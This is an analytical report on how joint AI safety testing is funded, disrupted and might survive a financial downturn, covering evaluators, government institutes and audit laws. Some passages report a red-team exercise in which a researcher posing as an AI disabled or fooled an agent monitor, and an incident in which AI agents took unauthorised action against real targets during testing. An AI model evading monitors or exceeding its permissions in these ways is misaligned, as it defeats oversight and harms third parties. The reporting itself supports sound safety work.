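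Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own description of its access supports much of the criticism.

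Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter asking for the same access as senior staff. His organisation accepted less, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. A partner in a fighter programme can withhold money that the others need, but an evaluator can only decline the work, and the company may then choose someone less demanding. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

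### What obliges the companies to continue?

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House, promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the promise as voluntary. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But a company could keep its promise with a single small evaluation a year, and would owe no compensation if it stopped.

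Laws could bind the partners more tightly. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" that would test whether companies meet safety standards. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would also use such organisations.

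A licence would not settle who pays. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and helped with the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on company fees might start approving whatever they see. If the law required testing, a company would find it harder to drop the work when money is short, but the company could still look for the cheapest evaluator.

### Pooled money, parallel work and separate agreements

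In the table, "pooled" means several partners pay into one fund. In parallel work, each partner pays for its own share of a common exercise. A bilateral agreement is between one evaluator and one company, whether or not it involves payment.

| Type | Arrangement | Who pays | What the partners share | Commitment and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Alignment Project | Companies, charities and public bodies, over £27 million | Research results | Individual contributions, exit terms unclear |
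| Pooled | AI Safety Fund | Companies and donors, over $10 million at the start | Research results | Current contributions and exit terms unclear |
| Parallel | International Network | Apparently each government for itself | Tasks, translations, results and guidance | No known dues or notice period, members can skip exercises |
| Parallel | OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Apparently each company for itself | Model access and results | One exercise, no known duty to repeat it |
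| Bilateral | OpenAI with CAISI and with Britain's AISI | Governments pay the testers, OpenAI gives access | Early models and security findings | Voluntary |
| Bilateral | METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with access and equipment from Anthropic | Internal systems and staff knowledge | Strong publication rights, no known minimum period |
| Bilateral | Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access for testing safeguards | Length and exit terms unclear |
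| Bilateral | METR at OpenAI | METR's donors, with access from OpenAI | Records and versions of one model in training | One assessment planned, another under discussion |
| Bilateral | Apollo at OpenAI | Fee unclear, OpenAI provides computing | Selected models, data and staff | Four months |
| Bilateral | Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models and internal information | Transluce's work continues into 2027, Goodfire's end date unclear |

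## What disruptions have joint AI testing arrangements already met?

Political decisions have disrupted joint AI testing more often than funding losses have. Since 2025 the American government has renamed its testing institute twice, told it to stop publishing assessments of AI models and reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Most joint work still continued. The best-known loss of funding came in November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund closed.

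### Three names for the American institute

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order by President Biden. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside groups, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

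Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, writes that a working group on society and technology was proposed at NIST's first workshop for the institute. NIST later turned it into a group on safety and security, which Oduro sees as an early sign that concerns such as discrimination would receive lower priority.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact in government and sign voluntary testing agreements with companies. It would test models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, check foreign models for back doors, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

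Oduro thought this left little room for academics and civil society groups, but ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The two views are compatible, because CAISI kept testing models while serving a narrower group.

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of that order. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists much the same duties as in 2025, so this renaming probably matters less to partners than the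 first one.

### Lost directors and unpublished results

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The researcher's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

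The Wall Street Journal also reported in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order on AI testing into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president. Officials had also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the centre was still testing models internally.

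Microsoft's agreement, at least, is public. The company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes new or expanded partnerships with both the American and British institutes.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that in November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. The head of NIST was its acting director. Two unnamed former officials said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

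But the centre still published some work after June. In July it released a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its web page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out in mid-June. NIST's news page for November includes guidance on handling incidents while training and testing AI, issued under the centre's newest name. The halt seems to have been partial. However, both assessments cover Chinese models, so outsiders learn nothing from them about the new American models that foreign institutes most want to test.

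Closer White House control could affect partners even if the centre keeps testing. As a civilian agency, the centre could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

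### Cuts at NIST

In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. NIST's AI institute narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). NIST as a whole lost hundreds of people that year through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement.

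In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting more than a quarter of NIST's budget, $325 million out of about $1.2 billion, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. If NIST had spread the cut evenly, an institute with $10 million a year would have lost nearly $3 million. But the institute receives less than 1% of NIST's money, so managers could have spared it or closed it without much effect on the agency's total spending.

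It is unclear how much these cuts affected joint testing. The United States did not take part in the Network's joint exercise in 2025, the year of the threatened dismissals. That year the administration also changed the institute's mandate, and the institute did not take part in the AI summit in Paris. A staff shortage, a change of priorities or both could explain the US absence from the exercise.

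### The Network drops "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. All ten members stayed in the network.

The members described the new purpose differently. Britain's AI Security Institute said in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the Network would strengthen the science behind AI testing, because countries need shared ways to understand these systems. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the American centre, which hosted the San Diego meeting, took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

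The new name left out the word "safety", which the United States had already dropped from the name of its own institute. This may have made it easier for the Americans to stay. Members with different political aims can still agree on how to measure a model's abilities, much as SEMATECH's members kept working together after narrowing its mission.

In February 2026 the Network published the points its members agreed on, such as describing a test well enough for others to repeat it. Members had not settled how much to reveal about methods that could help someone misuse a model, or which tests to put first when money and staff are short. The agreed points don't require a member to test any particular model or publish the result, so a government can accept them all and still keep its findings secret.

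As coordinator, Britain was responsible for turning this list into guidance. The members finished the guidance in July, about a month after American officials told their own centre to stop publishing assessments.

The joint test of Kimi K3 came in the same month. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on how well it could carry out hacking tasks. The American and British governments shared an interest in the result, and publishing it could not embarrass an American company. Cooperation was therefore easy in this case, but the institutes' work on American models ran into more trouble.

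### When Washington cut off foreign users

In early 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

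On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later.

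The department cited a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. The order's literal wording also barred foreign government testers. It is unclear whether Britain's institute had to interrupt any work during those 18 days. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise restricted to selected American organisations.

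### What Britain confirmed about its access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to Britain's institute first. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But de Zoete confirmed that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so in early September it had lost access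 to Anthropic's newest model but not to OpenAI's.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that he did not name the others, so his statement does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked about this, Narayan said countries using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

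### What rests on press reports

The reason for the gap is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's summary of the Politico report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, attributes the request to the national cyber director's office.

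A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but neither the White House nor the companies publicly confirmed it. The American official told Politico that officials wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been their policy "with every new frontier model". That could explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain three weeks earlier, but the company may have had its own reasons.

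A request to wait for an American review is milder than a ban, but it could have much the same effect. Pre-release testing is useful only if the developer has time to fix the problems testers find. If the American review ended the day before a release, the British institute would be testing a model that people were already using.

On 11 October the Telegraph said the administration had reversed the reported request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's account, and the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. Narayan's statement the next day is consistent with a reversal. He attributed his confidence about future access to "the conversations we've had", but didn't say what the Americans had agreed to.

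More money would not have helped Britain here, because American companies own most of the models its institute wants to test, and the US government can tell them whom to share with. The British institute already has many times the budget of its American counterpart. A partner's government can disrupt a defence programme by withdrawing its own money, but a government can interrupt AI testing even when it isn't a party to the agreement between the company and the foreign institute.

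### Accidents during testing

Access can also stop because a test goes wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Investigators found no real-world harm, eWeek reported. In August Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. It paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened containment and monitoring.

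On 1 October the institute described changes to its own security and said that some work remained. Such a pause costs money, because better containment takes staff and equipment, even though it is neither a political decision nor a budget cut. A small evaluator could struggle to pay for these, and a company might reasonably refuse to give it a dangerous model until its containment improves.

### The collapse of FTX

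FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In February 2022 its charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, partly for research on the dangers of AI. By its own count, the fund had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments by the end of June. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments.

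The total loss to AI safety groups is unclear, because some had received their grants and others had only been promised them. American bankruptcy law can let creditors recover payments that a company made before it failed, so a group might have to return a grant it had already spent. Leaving a joint weapons programme can be expensive for the partner that leaves, but here the groups that lost their donor could have to pay.

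The Alignment Research Center, which then housed the evaluation team that became METR, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation and said it would return the money. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received $6.5 million, and FTX's administrators later sought records about the payments. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, only some of which worked on AI, agreed to repay $26.8 million.

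Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, replaced some of the money. It invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, and gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million that November. But it also temporarily paused most new commitments in the field and set a higher standard for later grants. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had less to give too, because he had made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company lost more than 60% of its share value in 2022.

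The Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI, but it closed before awarding them and never reopened. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes. Projects like this could continue with another donor, but on a much smaller scale.

FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Anthropic did not have to return this money because FTX had received shares in exchange, which the administrators sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The research groups had received grants, which gave FTX nothing to sell, so its creditors could recover that money only by asking for it back.

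Joint AI testing barely existed in 2022, so FTX's collapse shows how individual groups cope with losing a donor, not how a joint exercise would. FTX was also only one donor, and although technology shares fell that year, the AI industry was about to grow rapidly. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. The disruptions of 2025 and 2026 also came while AI companies were raising and spending record sums. Britain could turn to OpenAI's model when it lacked Anthropic's, and some of FTX's grantees could turn to Open Philanthropy. Neither would have had such a good alternative if every company and donor had been short of money at once.

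## Would joint AI testing survive a financial downturn?

A financial downturn would probably shrink joint AI testing without ending it. Testing costs so little compared with building AI models that companies and governments would save almost nothing by stopping. But very little obliges them to continue, and some evaluators rely on donors whose wealth rises and falls with technology shares.

### Is money for AI running short?

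Investors became much less willing to pay for AI in the autumn of 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its share value between 6 October and 20 November, and that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9%. Anthropic first sold shares to the public that November, at $83 each. A week later they traded as low as $73.85, according to *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (CNA, 2026).

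Nvidia fell partly because its chief executive resigned over a scandal, though the board later reinstated him. But Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that one company's crisis cannot explain a fall across the whole market, and points to how AI companies pay for their growth. The European Central Bank found that most of the big American cloud companies now spend more than their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow the difference. Lenders are charging some borrowers high rates. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, reached almost 18%.

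OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Adevărul's *Lovitură pentru giganții AI*, which cites the Financial Times.

By early December, financing had weakened much more clearly than sales. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was more than double that of a year earlier, and Anthropic recently reported annualised revenue of $81 billion. The economist Joseph Brusuelas, quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, thought the AI bubble was "deflating" rather than bursting.

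The evidence on public budgets is mixed. The White House's science adviser told Congress in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $5 billion will come from existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, and will pay for scientists to use AI, not for testing it. In October, Britain promised its AI testing institute more money. Governments do not seem to be cutting AI testing in general, but a recession would lower their tax receipts and could change that.

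### Which funders would have less to give?

Among the large donors, Coefficient Giving is the most obviously exposed to a fall in technology shares. It has given Epoch AI more than $34 million since March 2025, and its main donor made his fortune at Facebook, now called Meta. Meta is one of seven technology companies whose combined market value fell by more than $4 trillion in six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). When Meta's shares collapsed in 2022, Coefficient Giving raised its standard for new grants.

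Anthropic's shares may soon support a much larger group of charities. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and that about half of its staff take part in a programme for donating theirs. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, so one of them who pledges 10,000 shares directs 40,000 to charity. That gift would be worth $3.8 million at $95 a share, the price early on the first day of trading, and just under $3 million at $73.85.

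Most of this money has not reached charities. KSL's article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A long fall in the share price could therefore reduce the gifts before anyone makes them. Even so, charities could end up with more than they had before the listing, because almost none of this wealth was available to give away until now.

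METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, so it would neither gain from the windfall nor be hurt by its decline. Its donors include older foundations such as Packard and Pew, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and technology founders, and a fall in AI shares would not affect them all equally. METR also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, so a government that cuts its testing budget could weaken METR as well as its own institute.

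Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced links between AI investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He questions whether the public can trust such evaluators to be independent. The same links also create a financial risk, because one fall in AI shares could reduce donations to several evaluators at once. His map of these links does not show how much of each organisation's income comes from these sources, so the size of the risk is unclear.

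### How well does the defence comparison hold?

Governments have some of the same reasons to hold back from joint AI testing as from joint defence projects. They want to control technology that matters to national security, and they worry about depending on another country for it. Britain learned in September that its institute can lose access to an American model however well funded it is. Secrecy also limits cooperation, because a test that reveals how to misuse a model can be as sensitive as a weapon design. Members of the International Network have not settled how much to share.

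Countries that do not pay also get some of the benefits, because the Network's guidance is free. SEMATECH had a similar problem once outsiders could buy the machines its members had helped develop.

The biggest difference between joint defence procurement and joint AI testing is cost. The $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months is less than a thousandth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares. A ministry may save billions by leaving a fighter programme, while an AI company that stops helping outside testers saves some computing and staff time.

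Evaluators need access more than money. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The work took one person's time, but it could not have been done without Anthropic's permission, however much funding was available.

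In December Apollo Research warned that limits on its access at OpenAI might prevent it from reaching a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). More funding would not solve that problem.

AI testing also has almost nothing like the termination liability that kept partners in MEADS until they had finished the prototypes, so a partner can leave after any exercise. Test results go out of date quickly. An air force can use a transport aircraft for decades even if it arrives three years late, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in less than three months. A budget cut that delays a test by that long can make the result nearly useless.

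Defence partners faced strong financial pressure to leave joint programmes and high costs if they did, whereas AI testers face little financial pressure to leave and low costs if they do. A downturn therefore threatens joint testing less than it threatened weapons programmes, but a political quarrel or the loss of a contact inside a company can do more damage.

### What would an evaluator cut first?

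Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of 100, with 50 from donors, 30 from governments and 20 from fees. If donations halve and fees fall by a quarter in a downturn, while government funding stays the same, the budget falls to 70 (25 + 30 + 15).

Suppose an AI testing body spends 80 on its own tests and 20 on joint exercises, and then its budget is cut by 30%. If it cancels every joint exercise, it still has to cut spending on its own tests from 80 to 70. If it spreads the cut evenly, it spends 56 on its own tests and 14 on joint exercises.

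Most managers would probably cut the joint exercises first. They can skip one without laying anyone off or breaking a contract, and donors mainly judge them on their own reports. European ministries similarly cut joint research much more than national research after 2008.

The choice changes if a funder sets conditions. If the government reserves 20 of its 30 for joint exercises, those continue in full, but the evaluator then has 50 for its own work, a cut of more than a third. The condition would keep the exercises funded while weakening the evaluator that has to carry them out.

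The answer also depends on whether joint testing saves money. Suppose a new test costs 12 units to develop. Three evaluators could share this and pay 4 each, plus perhaps 2 each for coordination. An evaluator that left would save 6 but have to spend 12 to build the same test alone. Evaluators short of money should therefore keep joint projects that replace their own work and drop those that only compare results they already have.

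The mix of funders matters even more than these choices. The next table applies the same assumptions to four evaluators that each start with 100. The last column shows the result if government money also falls by a fifth.

| Main source of money | Donations | Government | Fees | Budget left | Budget left if government money also falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 64 |
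| Donors | 90 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 53 |
| Government | 10 | 80 | 10 | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Paying clients | 10 | 10 | 80 | 75 | 73 |

The evaluator that relies on donors loses almost half its budget, while the one that relies on government loses very little at first. Governments often cut later than private funders. European ministries protected their equipment and research spending for about two years after the financial crisis began. A government institute might therefore have its worst year when donors are already recovering.

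These budgets exclude in-kind help from companies, such as the free computing METR receives. If that help is worth 10 a year and the companies withdraw it, the mixed evaluator has to cover another 10 in costs from its remaining 70.

### A conditional forecast

The percentages in the next table are rough judgements, since joint AI testing has never been through a long downturn. The downturn estimates are for a case in which AI shares stay below half their October 2026 value throughout 2027, donations and fees fall as in the example, and government testing budgets stay flat. The middle column gives the estimated chance of each outcome without such a downturn.

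| Outcome in 2028 | Without a downturn | With a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| At least five governments in the International Network run a joint exercise | 80% | 70% |
| At least two leading AI companies test each other's models and publish the results | 35% | 30% |
| At least two independent evaluators publish a joint test or investigation | 90% | 75% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI both still host embedded evaluators | 65% | 55% |

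The downturn lowers every estimate, but by no more than 15 percentage points. Several arrangements look uncertain even if money remains plentiful.

### The government network

The Network would probably continue because its members pay for their own work and do not depend on AI companies' revenue. Most exercises use staff the institutes already employ. Members also get help they could not easily replace, such as people who can check a model's answers in Kiswahili or Korean. Governments that ran short of money could take a smaller part or skip a year, as the United States did in 2025.

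Europe's pooled defence research gives serious reason to doubt that joint AI testing would survive a downturn. Like joint testing, that research was cheap and easy to leave, yet ministries cut it at once and protected their own laboratories. Governments may likewise protect their own AI institutes and cut joint testing. The forecast is still 70% because the Network needs less new money for each exercise than those research projects did. But it relies on a few members to organise the work, and if Britain and Singapore both cut back, the others might not replace them.

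### Company consortia

OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests in 2025 cost little, so competition, rather than a shortage of money, would be the main reason to avoid another in a downturn. The companies would be fighting over fewer customers and investors. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and OpenAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027. An embarrassing test result published by a rival could directly affect a company's share price.

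A consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum could survive a downturn without doing any joint testing. Its members might keep meeting and writing guidance because neither activity exposes anyone's weaknesses.

SEMATECH's history suggests AI companies might cooperate more in a downturn. Its members raised their contributions after federal funding ended, because sharing research saved them money. AI companies could likewise share the cost of building difficult tests for biological or hacking risks. They would save less, though, because each company would still have to test its own models and fix any problems it found.

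### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators already work together on a small scale. METR and Epoch AI built a benchmark called MirrorCode, which tests whether AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR also worked with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Projects like these need only two willing organisations, so some would probably continue even if donations halved.

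METR is also well prepared. If donors had planned to pay its $71 million over three years and then halved their payments, it would still receive about $12 million a year, not far below the $15 million it sought for 2026. It would have to give up planned growth but could keep most of its current staff.

Smaller evaluators have less protection, which is the main weakness of the forecast. If Bak-Coleman is right that many of them depend on overlapping donors, their funding could fall at the same time. METR might then still publish its own reports but have fewer partners. A merger could save a failing group's staff and tests, but would leave one fewer organisation to disagree with the others.

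### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI would save very little by removing embedded evaluators. METR did its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, Anthropic pays Accenture, and both companies plan to spend at least $1 billion each on AI safety over the next five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. A company under financial pressure could spend less than planned.

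Accenture might also be reluctant to criticise Anthropic in a downturn. The two companies sell AI services together, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Damaging that partnership could cost Accenture much more than losing the evaluation work.

Embedded work is fragile because it depends on cooperation from people inside the company. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC (2026). If layoffs followed, the remaining staff might be even more careful about what they told an evaluator. OpenAI could also let Apollo's four-month project end without starting another, much as a defence ministry can decline to sign the next phase of a programme.

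Public pressure could keep the evaluators in place. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. Such a lawsuit could protect embedded testing if the company wants outside experts to confirm that it has improved, but it could narrow the testing if the company's lawyers worry that an evaluator's findings will help the other side in court.

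### Could a downturn improve joint testing?

Institutes and evaluators might have more reason to share the cost of tests that each would otherwise build alone if their budgets shrink. Evaluators such as METR could also find it easier to hire if companies lay off researchers.

Slower model releases could help even more. Suppose four companies together release 24 important models a year, and their evaluators have enough staff to examine 12 properly. If the evaluators lose 30% of their budget, they can examine only about eight. But if the companies also release half as many models, those eight are two-thirds of the total, compared with half before the downturn.

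One investment strategist quoted by NDTV Profit thinks AI data centre construction might slow because borrowing is becoming more expensive and revenue is lagging. Croucher thinks the sell-off could make the industry more disciplined. Neither claims that companies will release models less often.

Companies might even release models faster. According to Adevărul, OpenAI missed its revenue target partly because GPT-6.2's launch had less impact than the company expected. A company that needs better sales to satisfy investors has a reason to hurry its next model and give testers less time. It can also keep improving models with computing it has already paid for.

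Defence cooperation offers only modest support for the view that joint AI testing would survive a financial downturn. Budget cuts started the talks that led to Europe's shared tanker fleet, but governments ordered the aircraft after their budgets had begun to recover. A similar delay in AI testing could leave many models without a proper joint assessment.

### Which protections would help?

Multi-year funding gives an evaluator time to adjust. If half of the 50 in donations in the budget of 100 were firm commitments, the evaluator would keep those 25 and half of the other 25, so its total budget would fall to 82.5 instead of 70. However, a donor may become unable to meet its commitments, as happened to charities that relied on FTX. Donors would protect evaluators better by transferring the money at the start, as the European Defence Fund does with part of its grants.

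An endowment could last much longer. At a yearly payout of 4%, an evaluator would need $500 million to receive $20 million a year. If the investments fell to $350 million, the payout would drop to $14 million. Basing the payout on the average value over the past three years would keep it at $18 million in the first year, although a longer fall would reduce it further. The endowment should also hold few AI shares, or it would lose value at the same time as the evaluator's other funders.

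Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could pay for such an endowment with less than 1% of its shares. The Fund held about $74 billion in stock on 23 November, but Anthropic has not said any of it will go to evaluators. Because Anthropic owns the Fund, a yearly grant would leave the evaluator dependent on a company it assesses. Transferring shares once to a separate trust, which then sold them, would reduce that dependence. METR and others would still have to decide whether they could accept money that came from an AI company.

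Governments could instead charge AI companies a levy on revenue. At their latest reported rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $131 billion a year. A levy of 0.05% would raise about $65 million, close to what METR raised in six months. If revenue fell by a quarter, the levy would raise only $49 million. Governments could avoid this by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among the companies, but each company would then pay a higher share of its revenue during a downturn, when it could least afford to.

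A levy would be one form of the pooled funding that Anthropic favours, and no company could opt out to save money. But the government would distribute the money, which would give it more influence over evaluators. That could be a problem in the United States, where officials have already told the government's own testing centre to stop publishing assessments.

Shared test facilities could give partners a stronger reason to stay. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Free software saves each user money but does not bind anyone to the group, because a partner can leave and keep using it. A secure site with its own computing hardware would be more like the tanker fleet, since a departing government would lose access to something it had helped buy. However, AI chips age much faster than aircraft, so members would need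 to keep paying for new ones. They would also need developers to bring their unreleased models to the site.

### What can audit laws protect?

A legal duty can make companies pay evaluators even when they would prefer to save the money. An Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, and CNBC reports that California, Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards a system of independent verification organisations. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, according to Founders Pledge.

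Not all of these duties create work for outside evaluators. Under the EU Act, a developer can do much of the testing itself, although the AI Office may appoint independent experts to examine a model. An annual audit also comes too late for some purposes, since a company can release several models between audits.

An audit law can support evaluators without making them cooperate. Suppose five AI companies each pay a different auditor $4 million a year. The auditors would receive $20 million in total, but they would be competing for the same clients, so they would have a reason to keep their best methods secret. Each company would get its report without any joint testing.

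Legislators could make some cooperation a condition of the licence. For example, they could require all five auditors to test the same model once a year, explain any differences in their results and publish the methods that are safe to share. If this cost $1 million in total, it would use 5% of their fees. The auditors could then learn whether a model had passed because it was safe or because one of them had used a weak test.

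The financial benefit would also go mainly to evaluators that charge fees. If a law had kept fees from falling in the earlier example, the mixed evaluator would have 75 left instead of 70, while the one that relies on paying clients would have 95 instead of 75. METR would gain no income from an audit requirement unless it began to accept payment for its assessments.
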